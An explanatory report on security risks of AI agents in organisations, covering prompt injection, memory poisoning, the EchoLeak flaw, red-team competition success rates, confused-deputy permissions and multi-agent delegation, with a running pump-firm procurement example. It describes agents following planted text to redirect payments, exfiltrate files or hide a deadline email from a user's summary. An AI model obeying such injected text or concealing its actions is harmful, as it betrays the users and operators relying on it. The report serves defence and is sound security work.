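# Security risks from AI agents acting within socio-technical systems

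## AI agents and the socio-technical systems they join

An AI agent is a system that uses a language model to plan and take actions through tools over several steps, with limited supervision. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. A tool is a software function the agent can call, such as sending mail, querying a database or running code. Organisations use agents to sort support tickets, restore locked accounts, install software updates and handle purchasing. People did all of these jobs before, with their own habits and rules, and many of the jobs involve somebody outside the organisation. An agent's security therefore depends not only on its code but also on who reads its messages, who may instruct it and what reaches it from outside.

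A socio-technical system consists of people, technology and their surroundings working as a whole, so that a change in one alters the others. The idea is decades older than AI agents and comes from studies of British coal mines.

### How an agent works

*Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, describes an agent as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding", ordinary software that equips the model with tools. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote with cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, adds memory, external data sources, planning workflows and the agent's privileges.

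A service-desk assistant described in *Human Society-Inspired Approaches to Agentic AI Security* (Abuadbba, Sultan and colleagues, 2026) shows how these parts fit together. When it receives the complaint "I can't access my account", it plans to verify the person's identity, check for recent failed logins, confirm the account's status, trigger an approved reset and record all this in the ticket.

The scaffolding first assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives when it chooses its next action. Here that means the organisation's standing instructions, the employee's complaint, descriptions of the available tools and perhaps some notes from memory, the information the agent keeps from one task to the next. The model then writes text that may include the plan, along with a request in a fixed format that names a tool and fills in its inputs, such as a search of the login records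 for this username. The model only writes the request. The scaffolding, or the system it calls, checks that the agent's permissions cover the search, runs it and adds the result to the context. Then the model runs again on the longer text. If the records show a string of failed attempts and a locked account, the next request will probably be for the reset. This loop repeats until the model writes a closing message instead of a tool request, or until the scaffolding reaches a limit on steps or cost.

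Two details of this loop matter a great deal for security. First, instructions and information both arrive in the context as text, which makes prompt injection possible. In a prompt injection, the model takes text as an instruction although its author has no authority to give one. Second, the agent acts with its own permissions rather than the user's. The employee cannot reset accounts herself, but she can ask the assistant to do it. A trusted program that someone tricks into using its own permissions in this way is called a "confused deputy".

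Designers can set triggers, which are conditions under which an agent starts work without a request. Some agents also create sub-agents to handle parts of a task. People still set the goals, constraints and permissions, as the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) noted, but the agent then takes actions over time instead of only offering advice.

A chatbot could have told the same employee how to request a reset. If its advice was wrong, nothing would happen until she or a technician acted on it, and either might notice the mistake first. That pause is an unplanned safeguard, and an agent removes it unless somebody deliberately restores it. NIST's criterion is "persistent changes outside of the AI agent system itself", such as a reset password, a sent message or a deleted file, which remain after the conversation ends. Some changes are easy to reverse, but others are not, and NIST asked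 respondents how far anyone can yet undo an agent's unwanted actions.

When an agent acts over several steps, its mistakes can also build on each other. If the first search returns the records of a different employee with a similar name, each later step can be sensible and still be about the wrong person. Loose goals add to the difficulty because the agent fills in what the person left out. The Australian Cyber Security Centre lists the ability to accomplish "underspecified objectives" as a characteristic of agents, and this ability is much of the reason for using one.

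### The coal-mine studies

In 1949 Britain's newly nationalised coal industry was mechanising, but productivity was not rising as fast. Men were leaving the mines, and absence among those who stayed averaged 20 per cent. Eric Trist, a founding member of the Tavistock Institute in London, recalled in *The evolution of socio-technical systems* (1981) that his trainee Ken Bamforth, a former miner, went back to his old colliery in South Yorkshire and reported on a seam where small groups ran their own work. The miners swapped jobs and shifts with very little supervision. Absence was low, accidents were infrequent and output was high.

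The men told the researchers that they had adapted the pattern from the days before mechanisation, when a small group was responsible for the whole cycle of getting coal. Longwall mining ended that. It enlarged the scale of the work, which managers split into single tasks with one man on each, leaving supervisors to coordinate them. The regional coal board, which was trying to tighten managerial control, stopped the research on the new seam and objected to any mention of it in print. Trist and Bamforth's founding paper of 1951 is therefore about the conventional longwall method and its effects on the men who worked it.

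In *Alternative Work Organizations*, Trist, Higgin and colleagues later compared two longwall faces in the Durham coalfield. The faces were in the same seam at neighbouring pits and used the same cutting technology. On the conventional face, 38 men worked in 14 separate groups, each with its own task and pay. Cuttermen were paid by the yard, so they cared little about leaving coal for the fillers to dig out. The fillers left an average of 11 per cent of the coal behind, and the next shift had to clear it before starting its own job. In all, about a quarter of the time at the face went on extra work that one group had made for another. On the second face, 41 men shared a single pay note and rotated through the tasks, and work outside the main cycle took up less than 1 per cent of the time.

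The second face produced 95 per cent of what the researchers estimated it could. The conventional face produced 67 per cent of its estimated potential, or 78 per cent after an allowance for its poorer haulage. The absence rate was 8.2 per cent on the second face and 20 per cent on the conventional one.

This comparison covers only one pair of coal faces. Trist and colleagues thought it was enough to establish the direction of the effect but not its size, and they expected the best conventional faces to outperform the worst of the others. In 1981, Trist gave a less detailed account of the Durham work, in which output was 25 per cent higher and accidents, sickness and absence fell by half on faces that differed only in work organisation. The detailed comparison is safer to rely on because it describes the differences in coal height and haulage that its figures had to allow for.

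Even on the cautious reading, very similar equipment gave quite different results, and much of the loss occurred where one group handed over to the next. The conventional face did suffer from broken conveyor belts and neglected equipment, but Trist and colleagues traced part of the trouble to how the work was organised, because faces that fell behind kept drawing men away from maintenance. Repairing the machines alone would not have removed that cause. Trist's colleague Fred Emery later turned the lesson into a principle he called joint optimisation. The technical and social sides of a work system follow different laws, but neither produces anything without the other, so trying to perfect one alone leaves the whole system worse than it could be.

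Trist and Emery also borrowed the idea of an open system from the biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy. An open system takes in materials and information from its surroundings and has to stay stable as those surroundings change. A mine, for example, depends on its geology and the price of oil, neither of which its managers control.

### Three subsystems

Later writers settled on the social, technical and environmental subsystems, which Abbas and Michael (2023) review in *Socio-Technical Theory*. In an organisation that uses AI agents, the three subsystems are as follows.

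The social subsystem is the people in and around the organisation, with their roles, habits, rules and trust in one another. The technical subsystem is the models, software, data, credentials and networks that the work relies on. The environment is what lies outside the organisation's control but affects it or is affected by it, including suppliers, the open web, other organisations, law and physical infrastructure. This definition of the environment is narrower than that of Abbas and Michael, who include conditions inside the organisation. The narrower definition is more useful for security because an organisation can change its own rules and software but can only prepare for what a supplier or a stranger may do.

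The parts of a socio-technical system are distinct, but understanding one requires understanding the others. Trist and Bamforth, whom Abbas and Michael quote, argued in 1951 that relations among the miners made sense only in light of "the detailed engineering facts" and how the whole technology behaved underground. Conversely, whether a permission is dangerous depends on who can ask the agent to use it.

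AI agents fit a little awkwardly into the old division between technical and social subsystems. Abbas and Michael reproduce a comparison in which technical systems are controllable and preprogrammed, while social systems improvise and can always challenge control. An agent is software, yet it improvises. Abuadbba and colleagues, whose "4C" framework sorts the risks of agents into four layers, think that agents are starting to look less like tools and more like participants in a society. That describes their behaviour well enough, but agents still belong in the technical subsystem, as an unusually unpredictable part of it. An agent holds no office, cannot answer for what it does, and gets its credentials and whatever authority it has from the organisation.

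The Tavistock researchers measured tonnage and absence in coal mining, not resistance to attack, so it is unclear whether their theory applies to security. *Socio-technical systems cybersecurity framework* (Malatji, Von Solms and Marnewick, 2019) explicitly applies it. The paper sorts the practices in several existing security frameworks into social, technical and environmental ones, and argues that neglecting any of these dimensions leaves a gap in an organisation's security. It calls for equal emphasis on all three, but leaves validation in a working organisation for later. The demand for equality seems too strong, since nothing in the coal studies implies that the three matter equally everywhere. It is easier to accept the weaker claim that examining only the software is not enough. *Socio-technical aspects of Agentic AI* (Donta, Saleh and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar position on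 agents, arguing, also without measurements, that their behaviour is the joint product of algorithms, data, organisational practices, regulation and social norms.

### Some security terms

Security specialists usually ask whether a system protects three properties: confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means only those with a right to information can see it. Integrity means data and actions are correct and nobody has altered them without authority. Availability means the system works when people need it. The attack surface is all the points where someone could try to get in or interfere, and each tool, data source and memory store an agent uses adds to it. A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass between parties that are trusted to different degrees.

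Specialists developed these terms for ordinary software, but they also apply to agents. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement among respondents to NIST's call for evidence that the basic principles of cybersecurity still apply to agents but need adapting. NIST made one such adaptation in the call itself, which covers attacks but also models that no attacker has touched and that still threaten confidentiality, integrity or availability, for instance by satisfying the literal wording of a goal in a harmful way.

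### A procurement agent

A firm that makes pumps might give part of its purchasing to an agent. The agent would read mail from suppliers, consult the firm's contracts, draft orders and ask a manager to approve payments. The Australian Cyber Security Centre uses a similar case, but its agent also manages the approvals.

The firm is the agent's operator, the person or organisation that deploys the agent and has authority over it. A supplier is an outsider, someone who can reach the agent but has no authority over it. Outsiders are not necessarily hostile, and most are just doing business.

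A supplier emails to say that the price of valve housings will rise from €25 to €26 next month. The email triggers the agent, and the scaffolding places the email's text in the model's context. The model requests a search of the contracts, which shows that the supplier may raise prices by up to 5 per cent a year, so the 4 per cent increase is allowed. A second search shows that stocks are low. The agent drafts an order for 400 housings and sends the purchasing manager a short summary with the total, €10,400, and a link to the contract. She reads it and approves the order. The ordering tool sends the order, the payment tool schedules the payment, and the agent saves the new price in its memory.

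| Subsystem | What belongs to it in the pump firm |
|---|---|
| Social | The manager who approves payments; the buyers who used to write the orders and still handle odd cases; the accounts staff; the rule that no payment goes out without approval; the firm's trust in suppliers it has known for years |
| Technical | The model and its scaffolding; the context and the memory; the mail, contract, stock, ordering and payment tools; the agent's credentials and permissions; the approval screen |
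| Environment | The suppliers and their mail systems; the bank; the company that runs the model; contract and payment law |

Some things belong in more than one row. The firm rents its model over the internet, so the model does technical work inside the firm while another company decides when to update it. A contract is both a file in a database and a promise that a court may enforce. Approval needs both a button and a person who has read what they are approving.

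That morning's work crosses several trust boundaries. The supplier's mail crosses one when it enters the agent's context, and the payment instruction crosses another on its way to the bank. The agent's summary to the manager also crosses one, even though it stays within the organization, because she has authority that the agent lacks and bases her decision largely on the summary.

Routine changes in one of the three subsystems can also affect the others. Suppose a large supplier switches from monthly to weekly invoices. Only the environment has changed, but the agent, running the same software, now sends the manager about four times as many requests for that supplier. She must find more time, read each request faster, or persuade the firm to let small payments through without her approval.

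## Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

At the pump firm, the procurement agent's context contained the text of a supplier's price notice alongside the firm's standing instructions. Suppose the notice had also included an instruction to send future payments to a different bank account. A buyer in the old purchasing office would probably have called the supplier to check. The agent might also recommend a check, or it might treat the sentence as an order and start changing the payment details. Training makes that mistake less likely, but the model's design does not rule it out.

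### Why a model mixes up instructions and data

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words converted into numbers. The model receives its context as "one undifferentiated sequence of tokens" (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining prompt injection*) and predicts the next token from it.

The scaffolding usually adds markers to separate parts of the input, such as a user's message and a tool's result. Developers train models to give some of these parts more authority than others, and the training helps. But the markers are tokens too, and the model's learned habit of following them can fail. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a study of automated attacks on agents, cites research finding that when injected text imitates a user's style, the model represents it internally as the user's text, even inside markers that label it as a tool's output. The degree of this confusion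 predicts whether the attack will work.

Older software had a similar problem, and engineers solved it. Programs send commands to databases in a language called SQL. A carelessly built website pastes the text from its search box directly into an SQL command, so a visitor who types a fragment of SQL can change what the command does and perhaps read or alter the whole database. Parameterised queries prevent this attack, which is called SQL injection. The programmer writes the command with a blank in it and supplies the visitor's text separately. The database then always treats that text as a value for the blank, not as part of the command.

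In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C (2025), a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued that language models have no equivalent of parameterised queries. Those queries prevent SQL injection because a database handles commands and data differently, whereas a language model only predicts the next token. Developers can train the model to favour instructions from certain places, label untrusted passages or scan for suspicious wording, but the underlying mechanism still doesn't separate instructions from data. He thought it "very possible" that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as fully as parameterised queries fixed SQL injection. A programmer can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he called language models "inherently confusable", so an organisation can only make the confusion rarer and limit the damage.

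This argument covers current models and doesn't prove that no future design could do better, but it does seem to rule out a guarantee that rests on the model alone. Failure rates could still become very low, and ordinary software around the model can block an action whatever the model writes. David C also feared that generative AI would follow the same pattern as SQL. Attacks on SQL peaked around 2010, when many websites already depended on it, and better defaults came only after a decade of breaches. Organisations are now building generative AI into most of their applications.

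Injected text does not have to look like a command. *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) describes giving two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, an algebra quiz with five printed questions. One version of the file also contained a sixth problem that was invisible on the page but present in the text that software extracts. Both assistants noticed something odd about the document but solved the sixth problem anyway. This did no harm, but a filter that looks for suspicious commands would probably let an algebra problem through, and a teacher checking the printed page would have seen nothing wrong.

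### Direct injection, indirect injection and memory poisoning

In a direct injection, the attacker writes to the agent. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, a 2025 paper by Zou and colleagues, gives an example in which a user gets a medical AI assistant to look up and disclose another patient's records. The operator at least knows that such an attack comes through the conversation.

In an indirect injection, the attacker plants text where the agent will read it and never interacts with the agent directly. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) lists documents, tool results, tickets and web pages as possible carriers. David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score CVs. An applicant hides an instruction in a CV to approve it, and the recruiter sees an ordinary CV. The victim is the user, who only asked for a score. NIST uses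 the term "agent hijacking" for cases where planted text leads an agent to take harmful actions.

An operator cannot simply tell an agent to ignore what outsiders write. The firm wants its procurement agent, for example, to act on the new price in the supplier's email. The agent has to accept some of the supplier's facts without following any of the supplier's orders, but a notice of new bank details can be read as a fact or an order.

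Memory poisoning is a form of injection in which hostile text causes an agent to save a false note in its memory. The note returns to the agent's context during later tasks, long after the original message has gone. In the pump firm, the false note might record that the accounts staff have already confirmed a supplier's new bank details. Weeks later, the agent drafts a payment, finds the note and uses the new account. Unless the memory records where each note came from, this one looks like the firm's own knowledge, and the manager sees what looks like a routine payment to a supplier she has known for years.

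Starting a new session clears an ordinary injection from the context, but it reloads a poisoned note from memory. Deleting the email does not remove the note. Specialists differ on whether this makes memory poisoning a separate problem from prompt injection. *X-AgentRed* (Jung, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, lists the two separately among the causes of harm by agents. OWASP, a non-profit that ranks common software weaknesses, includes persistent context in its 2026 entry on prompt injection, according to *第二週回顧* (Eric, 2026), a Taiwanese developer's review of his own tests.

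A single successful attack can affect many later tasks, which matters more than how the attack is classified. In *GreyZone*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested attacks on real agent applications and reset each application's stored data because one attack could otherwise influence the next run. A firm that uses an agent in its work cannot easily do the same, since a reset would also erase the useful things the agent has learned.

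### EchoLeak

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, became public in June 2025. Copilot is an assistant that draws on an employee's mail, files and messages. Hive Security, a security blog, gives the flaw's severity score as 9.3 out of 10 and describes it as the first "zero-click" prompt injection shown to work against an AI product in regular use. Zero-click means that the victim did not have to open a message or follow a link.

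The attack began with an email from a stranger to an employee. The email crossed a first trust boundary when the company's mail system accepted it, as mail systems normally do. The second crossing, which was more serious, happened when Copilot placed the email's text in the model's context during a routine task, such as summarising the mailbox. The model's input then contained text from someone with no authority in the company, in the same stream of tokens as the employee's own request.

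The model could then follow the planted instructions using the access that Copilot had on the employee's behalf. That access covered company documents that the employee had a right to see and the attacker did not, including files stored in OneDrive and SharePoint and files from the messaging service Teams. The data crossed the last boundary when it left the organisation for a server that the attacker controlled.

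The attacker did not need a stolen password or malicious software. The company wanted its systems to receive mail, summarise it and look up files, but combining these steps in one chain that could also send data outside the company created the danger. Training the employee to distrust odd links would not have made her safer, because the attack did not depend on anything she did.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, where Copilot runs. This spared customers from installing an update but left them entirely dependent on Microsoft for the fix. The fix closed this route, but the model still confuses instructions with data. The forty-second theft that Hive Security describes is an illustration of what the flaw allowed, not a record of a real theft.

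### How often injections succeed

The largest body of evidence comes from public competitions that offer prize money for making agents misbehave. Zou and colleagues ran one in March and April 2025, in which almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 simulated workplaces. More than 62,000 attempts got an agent to break its operator's policies, and every model showed every type of misbehaviour at least once.

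That is about 3.4 per cent of attempts. The paper's main success rates are higher because they are calculated per user session, and one session can contain many attempts. By that measure, direct attacks succeeded 5.7 per cent of the time and indirect ones 27.1 per cent. The gap was widest for forbidden actions, where direct attacks succeeded 4.2 per cent of the time and indirect ones 36.8 per cent. Participants chose their own methods and targets, so this was not a controlled comparison, but those choices alone probably don't explain such a large difference. The result is especially worrying for agents because many of them mainly read text written by other people.

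*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a follow-up competition limited to indirect injection, in which 464 people made some 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer hid what had happened. A program checked the first condition and an AI judge checked the second. In one scenario, a user asks for a summary of urgent mail. The planted text gets the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, so the user sees nothing wrong and misses the deadline.

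The attack success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were not reliably safer; the correlation was weak and not statistically significant. These rates do not show progress from the 27.1 per cent from 2025, because they are measured per attempt instead of per session and a successful attack had to be concealed as well as harmful. Dziemian and colleagues regard them as an upper bound for attacks confined to a single turn. Participants could read the conversation before writing their text and knew exactly which action they had to cause, information a real attacker would seldom have.

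Developers have since replaced the models tested in both competitions, and newer ones appear to resist injection better. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Mythos 5 had the best result so far on an outside benchmark from Gray Swan, the company that hosted the competitions. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test it covered, but acknowledged a regression in how the model handles some malicious instructions. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security company PromptArmor, has still produced successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

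Figures of this kind depend heavily on the attacker. Damianakis and Psounis cite a test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted an attacker in 60 per cent of scenarios when the attacker could adapt its text over 150 attempts. When the testers restricted the attacker to faking the boundaries between turns in a conversation, the model resisted in only 36 per cent. The unrestricted attacker could have used the same technique and should have done at least as well, so it must have missed attacks that would have worked. The 60 per cent figure therefore overstated the model's resistance, and the same may be true of any figure from a search that stopped too early.

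Testers have found other ways to be misled:

- *The attack may not suit the target.* The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a Gray Swan test that replays 85 recorded sessions from coding and personal agents, with hostile text inserted where a malicious outsider could have put it. Gray Swan trained its automated attacker against Claude models, so comparisons with other models need caution.
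- *The tool may never reach the weakness.* Zhou and colleagues ran four automated testing services against 10 open-source agent applications. Success rates were between 21.0 and 25.4 per cent, and together the services broke 18 of 46 scenarios. In the other 28, the agent may have resisted, or the services may have failed to find a way in.
- *A refusal can look like a success.* In one of Eric's tests, the program was looking for a marker phrase in the output and found it, but the model had only quoted the phrase while refusing.

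Salbego's October 2026 study compares 14 models by isolating one variable at a time and letting the attacks adapt. This is a better basis for ranking models than a competition in which people pick their own targets.

### One attempt and many

A success rate of 1 per cent sounds reassuring until an attacker tries repeatedly. If each attempt succeeds with probability s, it fails with probability 1 − s. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the odds of the next, all n of them fail with probability (1 − s)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

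1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

If s is 1 per cent and n is 100, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. The table also includes the lowest and highest rates from the 2026 competition.

| Success per attempt | After 10 attempts | After 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% |
| 8.5% | 59% | over 99.9% |

If an attack's success rate is halved, the attacker needs about twice as many attempts for the same chance of success, which is a small obstacle when messages cost almost nothing to send. Developers seldom publish how the chance of success grows with repeated attempts. When VentureBeat compared the disclosures of three developers in early 2026, only one gave figures for 1 to 200 attempts.

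The formula is useful as a warning but does not forecast breaches well, because real attempts are not independent. One reason is that vulnerability is concentrated in some firms. Suppose ten firms use agents, and nine of them never fall for an injection while the tenth does so 10 per cent of the time. The average success rate is 1 per cent. After 100 attempts on each firm, the tenth has almost certainly been breached and the other nine have not. Using the average rate, the formula predicts about six breached firms.

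Something like this happened in the competition. Participants made about 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 across 37 scenarios, and 0.5 per cent succeeded. If the attempts had been independent and evenly spread across scenarios, the formula would predict at least one success in about 30 of them. That estimate is rough because participants did not spread their attempts evenly, but it is far above the 13 scenarios in which they succeeded.

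But attackers can learn which texts work. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. An attacker with a proven text therefore has a success rate nearer 50 per cent than 0.5 per cent. Attacks that work on one model can also work on others. One participant's set of 63 nearly identical texts worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models, and the attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44 and 81 per cent of the time on the other models. An attacker could therefore test messages privately on a rented copy of a similar model and send the pump firm only the one that worked. That message might still fail, because the firm's tools and standing instructions would differ from those in the attacker's tests.

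Outside the laboratory, attackers also have only partial control over how many attempts they get. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), a benchmark of indirect attacks, notes that someone who plants text cannot control whether or when an agent reads it. Damianakis and Psounis add that each failed attempt is a chance to be caught. A hundred strange emails from one supplier should attract attention at the pump firm, if a person there still checks the mail.

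For these reasons, the most informative figure is the share of realistic scenarios in which an agent still resists after a stated number of attempts by an adaptive attacker. Zou and colleagues measured something close to this by replaying selected attacks that had worked in their competition. Models broke policy in 20 to 60 per cent of scenarios after one attempt, and most came close to 100 per cent after ten. Starting from attacks already known to work raises these numbers, but any prepared attacker would raise them too.

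### Criminal use in 2026

Criminals have begun to use the method. In July 2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. A month later, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for such attacks.

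Planted text shows that someone tried to get agents to pay, but it doesn't show that any agent did. Still, the attacker can make many attempts with little effort. A criminal who sends email has to find addresses and risks being blocked after the first few failures, whereas a web page has to be written only once, and every agent that visits it is another attempt. If 10,000 agents read the page and one in a thousand obeys, they send ten payments.

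The pump firm's agent could encounter such a page even if everyone the firm dealt with was honest. If the agent searched the open web to compare prices for valve housings, text from any site in the results could enter its context. The potential harm to the firm would then depend on what it had allowed the agent to do.

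## Permissions and borrowed authority

If the pump firm's agent has access to payments, a stranger who misleads it can act with the firm's authority. Programs with more authority than their users caused this kind of problem long before language models existed.

### The confused deputy

In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), the systems architect Norm Hardy told a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in its own directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to files there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. Because the compiler had permission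 to write to files in that directory, the operating system let it overwrite the records.

Hardy found no fault in the code that wrote the output, which was correct until someone added the licence. A rule against writing to the billing file would not have been enough, because the directory held other sensitive files. A ban on writing to the whole directory would have blocked people with a legitimate right to write there. The compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and Tymshare, and could not specify which one it was using for a particular file.

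Tymshare first added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred to use capabilities, which are tokens that identify a file and permit the holder to write to it. The customer gives the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name. A customer with no right to the billing file has no capability for it to give, so the compiler doesn't need to check whether the customer may write to the file.

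### Why agents are easily confused

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines the problem using R, the set of all permitted pairs of a party and a resource. An agent acts as a confused deputy when it uses a resource for a user and

(user, resource) ∉ R, but (agent, resource) ∈ R

The agent has permission to use a resource that the user is not allowed to use. In the paper's example, an employee without access to the personnel database asks for everyone's salary, and an agent with administrative access supplies the list.

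Agents easily get into this position because they tend to have broad permissions that last between tasks. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) notes that one agent may hold credentials for customer records, email, cloud computing and payments. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) gives the example of an agent summarising the open issues in one code repository. The agent needs two read-only tools, but its access token also covers every other tool in every other repository. Organisations accept these excess permissions because narrower tokens would interrupt the work more often.

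Models do not reliably avoid using permissions they don't need. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026), telling larger models each tool's privilege level cut premature use of over-privileged tools by half to two thirds. But most models still used those tools after trying the standard ones.

Agents also accept requests in ordinary language, and developers generally don't train models to check the authority of whoever prompts them, according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). *The Stochastic Deputy* (2026) argues that better reasoning cannot fix this, because instructions and attacks arrive through the same channel, but that Hardy's remedy still works. Suppose a tool looks up records for many client companies. If the model fills in the client's name, hostile text can get it to fill in a different one. Ordinary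 software can prevent this by setting the client before the model runs, so that the model cannot use the tool to look up anyone else's records.

Finally, other systems trust the agent's identity. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that the user who requested a task, the model that chose an action, the software that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request can all be separate. A service that checks only the credential will accept a request from an authorized agent even if the agent is acting for someone who lacks permission.

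### Calculating an agent's reach

Whoever can write into an agent's context can attempt every action that the agent has permission to take and that no separate check blocks. If P is the set of permitted actions and B is the set that a separate check blocks, the writer's reach is

P \ B

which means everything in P that is not in B. David C made much the same point when he advised designers to imagine the worst that could happen if an attacker had direct access to the agent's tools.

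The writer of hostile text can attempt these actions but may not succeed, because the model may refuse. The reach therefore helps to estimate the blast radius (the most damage that can follow if one component is compromised or fails), but not the likelihood of that damage. A check counts as separate only if it works regardless of what the model writes. An instruction telling the model never to change bank details does not count, because hostile text may cause the model to ignore it.

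Limiting an agent's tools isn't enough either. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, audited the public code of three toolkits for building agents: LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three let developers limit which tools an agent has, but by default none checks the details of each call, such as the payee or the amount, against the operator's rules. In a demonstration with a simulated payment system, LangChain's default settings let through a call that redirected a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account. Developers can add the missing check, so the audit does not show that every product built with these toolkits is exposed.

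The pump firm can work out its agent's reach by listing the agent's permissions and everyone who can write to the agent. The manager and the buyers can, but so can anyone who has the purchasing mailbox's address, any supplier whose contract the agent opens, and the author of any web page its searches return. The table shows what these outsiders can attempt before and after the firm removes two permissions.

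| Permission | Separate check | Within reach before | Within reach after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the purchasing mailbox | None | Yes | Yes |
| Read contracts | None | Yes | Yes |
| Read stock levels | None | Yes | Yes |
| Search the web | None | Yes | Yes |
| Save notes in memory | None | Yes | Yes |
| Draft orders and payments | None | Yes | Yes |
| Send orders | Manager's approval | No | No |
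| Schedule payments | Manager's approval | No | No |
| Send mail to any address | None | Yes | Permission removed |
| Change a supplier's bank details | None | Yes | Permission removed |

At first, eight of the ten actions are within reach. The manager has to approve every payment, but changes to bank details need no approval. An outsider who gets the agent to replace a supplier's bank details with their own can collect the payment when the manager approves a genuine invoice. Sending mail is dangerous in combination with other permissions. For example, an agent that can read contracts and write to any address can send one supplier's prices to a competitor.

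The firm returns the job of changing bank details to the accounts staff, who phone the supplier on a number they already have. It also has a buyer send the replies that the agent drafts. The reach falls from eight actions to six, but the improvement is larger than this suggests, because an outsider can no longer use the agent to redirect genuine payments and has lost the easiest way to get documents out. A smaller leak remains through the text of web searches, which leaves the firm. The accounts staff and buyers spend some extra time, and the manager still has to notice if a draft is wrong.

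Removing a permission is more reliable than telling the agent not to use it. A credential that the agent never receives "cannot be misused", however capable the model becomes (*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, 2026). The paper proposes choosing new permissions for each task. Organisations give people permissions by role because nobody could reissue them for every job, but an agent's task arrives as text that software can read. This seems promising as long as hostile text cannot influence the choice. Mellafe Zuvic insists that the operator's rules must never come from a model's output, since an injection that corrupts a request could also corrupt the rule meant to stop it.

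David C relays a stricter rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. While a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. The pump firm's suppliers have no right to see its stock levels, so under this rule an agent could not look up those levels while reading a supplier's price notice. The firm would have to divide the work among agents with different permissions.

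### When agents ask other agents

Dividing the work creates another route for an attacker. If agent A can send requests to agent C, then A's reach also includes whatever C will do in response:

reach of A = (P \ B for A) ∪ (what C will do at A's request)

The symbol ∪ denotes the union of the two sets. If C's only safeguard is its model's judgement, the second set may be as large as C's reach, because A's request enters C's context like any other text.

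Suppose the pump firm's accounts department later gets its own agent, which updates supplier records when the procurement agent reports a change. An outsider can then once again try to change bank details by writing to the procurement agent. That agent's list of permissions looks as safe as before, and the two departments may never have compared their agents' permissions.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* also describes a variant in which an agent that lacks a permission creates a sub-agent that has it. To prevent such gains, Surapani and colleagues want authority to shrink, or at least not grow, as it passes from one person or agent to the next along a delegation chain. The accounts agent would then need to know that the change of bank details began with a supplier's email, which it cannot learn from the procurement agent's valid credential.

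### The agencies' procurement scenario

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies described a similar hypothetical case in their May 2026 guidance. An organisation lets agents manage procurement approvals and communication with vendors. To reduce friction, it gives the procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only when it first deploys the agent. Over time, other agents begin to rely on the procurement agent's output.

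An attacker compromises a low-risk tool in an agent's workflow and can then use the agent's privileges. The attacker uses carefully worded requests to get the agent to modify contracts and approve payments, which an ordinary user could not do. No alert goes off, and the audit logs look legitimate because the actions appear under the identity of a trusted agent that routinely approves payments.

A tool's results enter the agent's context, so whoever controls the tool can write to that context. A tool with few permissions of its own may therefore be riskier than it seems, because its risk depends on what the agent can access and do.

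### Scope creep and outdated permissions

Permissions often grow beyond what an agent's work requires, which security specialists call scope creep. The agencies mention a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings instead of only the requesting user's, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. An organisation may grant too many permissions at the start, or add some for new jobs and never remove them.

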